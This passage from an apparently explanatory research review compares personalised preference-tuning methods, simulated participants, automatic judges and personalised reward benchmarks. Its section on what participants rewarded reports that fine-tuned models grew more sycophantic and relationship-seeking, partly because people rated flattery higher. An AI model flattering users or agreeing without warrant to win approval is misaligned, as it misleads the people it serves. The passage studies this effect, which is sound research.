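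This is probably the best evidence so far that personal training helps real people, but the two models differ in more than the participant's data. P-RLHF also adds trainable vectors and trains on two losses at once. Giving some participants another person's prefix, as Eldagla and colleagues did with reward directions, would have isolated the effect of the participant's own data. The pooled model may also have adapted to participants indirectly, if they returned to similar topics and phrasing.

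The old data still seems to have been relevant. When participants saw the statement they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. People tend to agree with their own words, but fewer than half edited the statement, and most edits were small. Over the same period, the share who used language models daily rose from 5% to 32%.

The poor result for prompting applies to relatively small open models with unoptimised prompts. *PRISM-X* describes the differences between the prompting conditions as minimal, but the average rating was 52 with demographic facts alone and 59 with the preference summary, a larger gap than the one between the personal and untuned models. With the summary, the prompted model did about as well as the untuned model, so most of the drop in ratings came from the demographic prompts.

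### What the participants were rewarding

The fine-tuned models wrote longer first responses, averaging 355 characters, compared with 306 for the untuned model and 262 for the prompted one. An extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being the favourite first response by 1.57. At that rate, the 49 extra characters over the untuned model would alone multiply the odds by about 1.25, close to the pooled model's 1.31 but further from the personal model's 1.46. When *PRISM-X* controlled for length, the pooled model lost much of its advantage, while the personal model kept a significant lead over the untuned one.

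Response length predicts people's preferences better in some datasets than in others. On Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues found that always picking the response with more words would be right only 50.8% of the time.

GPT-5.4 also rated the responses in PRISM-X's conversations on several traits, from 1 to 10. Fine-tuning raised sycophancy (flattery and unwarranted agreement) by 0.50 points, relationship-seeking by 0.63 and specificity by 0.46. Participants gave higher ratings to responses with more of each trait, even at equal length. One extra point of specificity was associated with 4.9 more rating points, one of sycophancy with 2.3 and one of relationship-seeking with 1.1.

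Multiplying these numbers gives a rough estimate of each trait's contribution: 2.2 rating points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. These correlations don't prove that the traits caused the higher ratings, but they suggest that participants mainly rewarded concrete answers and, to a lesser extent, flattery. An experiment lasting under an hour can't show whether a flattering assistant serves people well over months.

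Participants were more comfortable with personalisation based on what they deliberately tell a system. They gave methods that use explicit judgements (such as comparisons) or stated preferences an acceptability rating of 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from things like chat history or psychological traits.

### Simulated participants

*PRISM-X* repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on their demographics and what they had written about themselves. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the real participant's four conversations. In the other, it held its own conversations first.

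Both versions closely reproduced the overall popularity of the four models, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. However, each correlation is based on only four points, and the version given the real conversations reversed the order of the personal and pooled models.

For individuals, the simulation was much less accurate. To estimate the best achievable agreement, the researchers compared each participant's final ranking with the ranking implied by their own ratings in the same round. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for random ones and −1 for reversed ones.

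| Compared with the participant's ranking | Kendall's tau | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0 | 25% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o reading the real conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |

Even the participants' own ratings and rankings, given minutes apart, disagreed about the favourite in almost a third of rounds.

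The order in which the models were listed strongly affected GPT-4o's rankings. After its own conversations, it ranked the first model listed as the best 44.9% of the time and the last only 7.2%. People ranked the model in each position as the best between 23% and 29% of the time. The simulated participants also discussed different topics from real participants, such as universal basic income, and avoided some that real participants raised, such as abortion and immigration. They were more flattering and polished than real participants, and differed less from one another.

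This weakens the evidence for methods tested mainly on simulated PRISM participants, such as PReF. In an earlier test of P-RLHF with simulated participants, its models won 62 to 66% of turns against ordinary DPO, counting ties as wins. In *PRISM-X*, the corresponding advantage with real people was about 53 to 47. The experiments differed in other ways too, but a developer relying on the simulated one would have expected too much. Newer simulators with more detailed prompts may be more accurate.

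### Automatic judges and benchmarks

Automatic judges have similar problems even when they aren't imitating a particular person. Jha had three open models judge 2,500 MultiPref comparisons, and reversing the order of the responses reversed the verdict in 24 to 45% of cases. With one of the models, just 47% of verdicts stayed the same when only the output format changed, from a structured answer to a single symbol.

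All three judges also agreed with crowdworkers more than with experts, by 4 to 7 points. How well a judge agrees with humans therefore depends partly on which humans the researchers hired. A judge that matches one group's tastes better than another's can't fairly test a model meant to serve everyone.

Jha also found that experts and crowdworkers ranked the same six language models in the same order, despite disagreeing about many individual items. Averages can hide such disagreements, much as GPT-4o reproduced the popularity of four models without identifying what individual participants liked. The agreement on the ranking was partly luck. Jha estimates that with ten models spread over the same range, there would be an 86% chance that changing the group of annotators would change the order.

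A benchmark can avoid judges by fixing the right answer in advance. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions from real users, each with a list of points the user wanted an answer to address. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that addressed these points and one that avoided them. Human annotators scored the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's wishes and the second about 1.5.

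The best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash itself, picked the right response 72 to 76% of the time, depending on the topic. In the main test, the reward models received no information about the user and could only guess what a typical person asking the question would want, so 76% is rather high. The rejected responses were also slightly worse in general, scoring between 4.3 and 4.6 for helpfulness, while the others scored at least 4.9. Ma and colleagues nevertheless regard the result as a failure to personalise.

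With topics weighted by their number of questions, a pooled reward model fine-tuned for the benchmark scored 59%, variational preference learning 65% and PAL 50%, which is chance. These figures are weak evidence of how well the methods learn a person's taste from comparisons. The benchmark has only one question per user, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt the methods to work without earlier choices.

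People may not prefer a personalised response even when it uses what a system knows about the user. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) extracted facts and preferences from real users' past conversations and gave language models the relevant ones. Human judges found the personalised response no better than a generic one in 54.6% of cases, while language model judges gave personalised responses inflated scores. Reward models trained on the human ratings correlated only modestly with them. But the conversations came from anonymous users of a public chatbot, so other people judged the responses on their behalf. Someone who has read a few facts about a user may not recognise a response the user would have liked.
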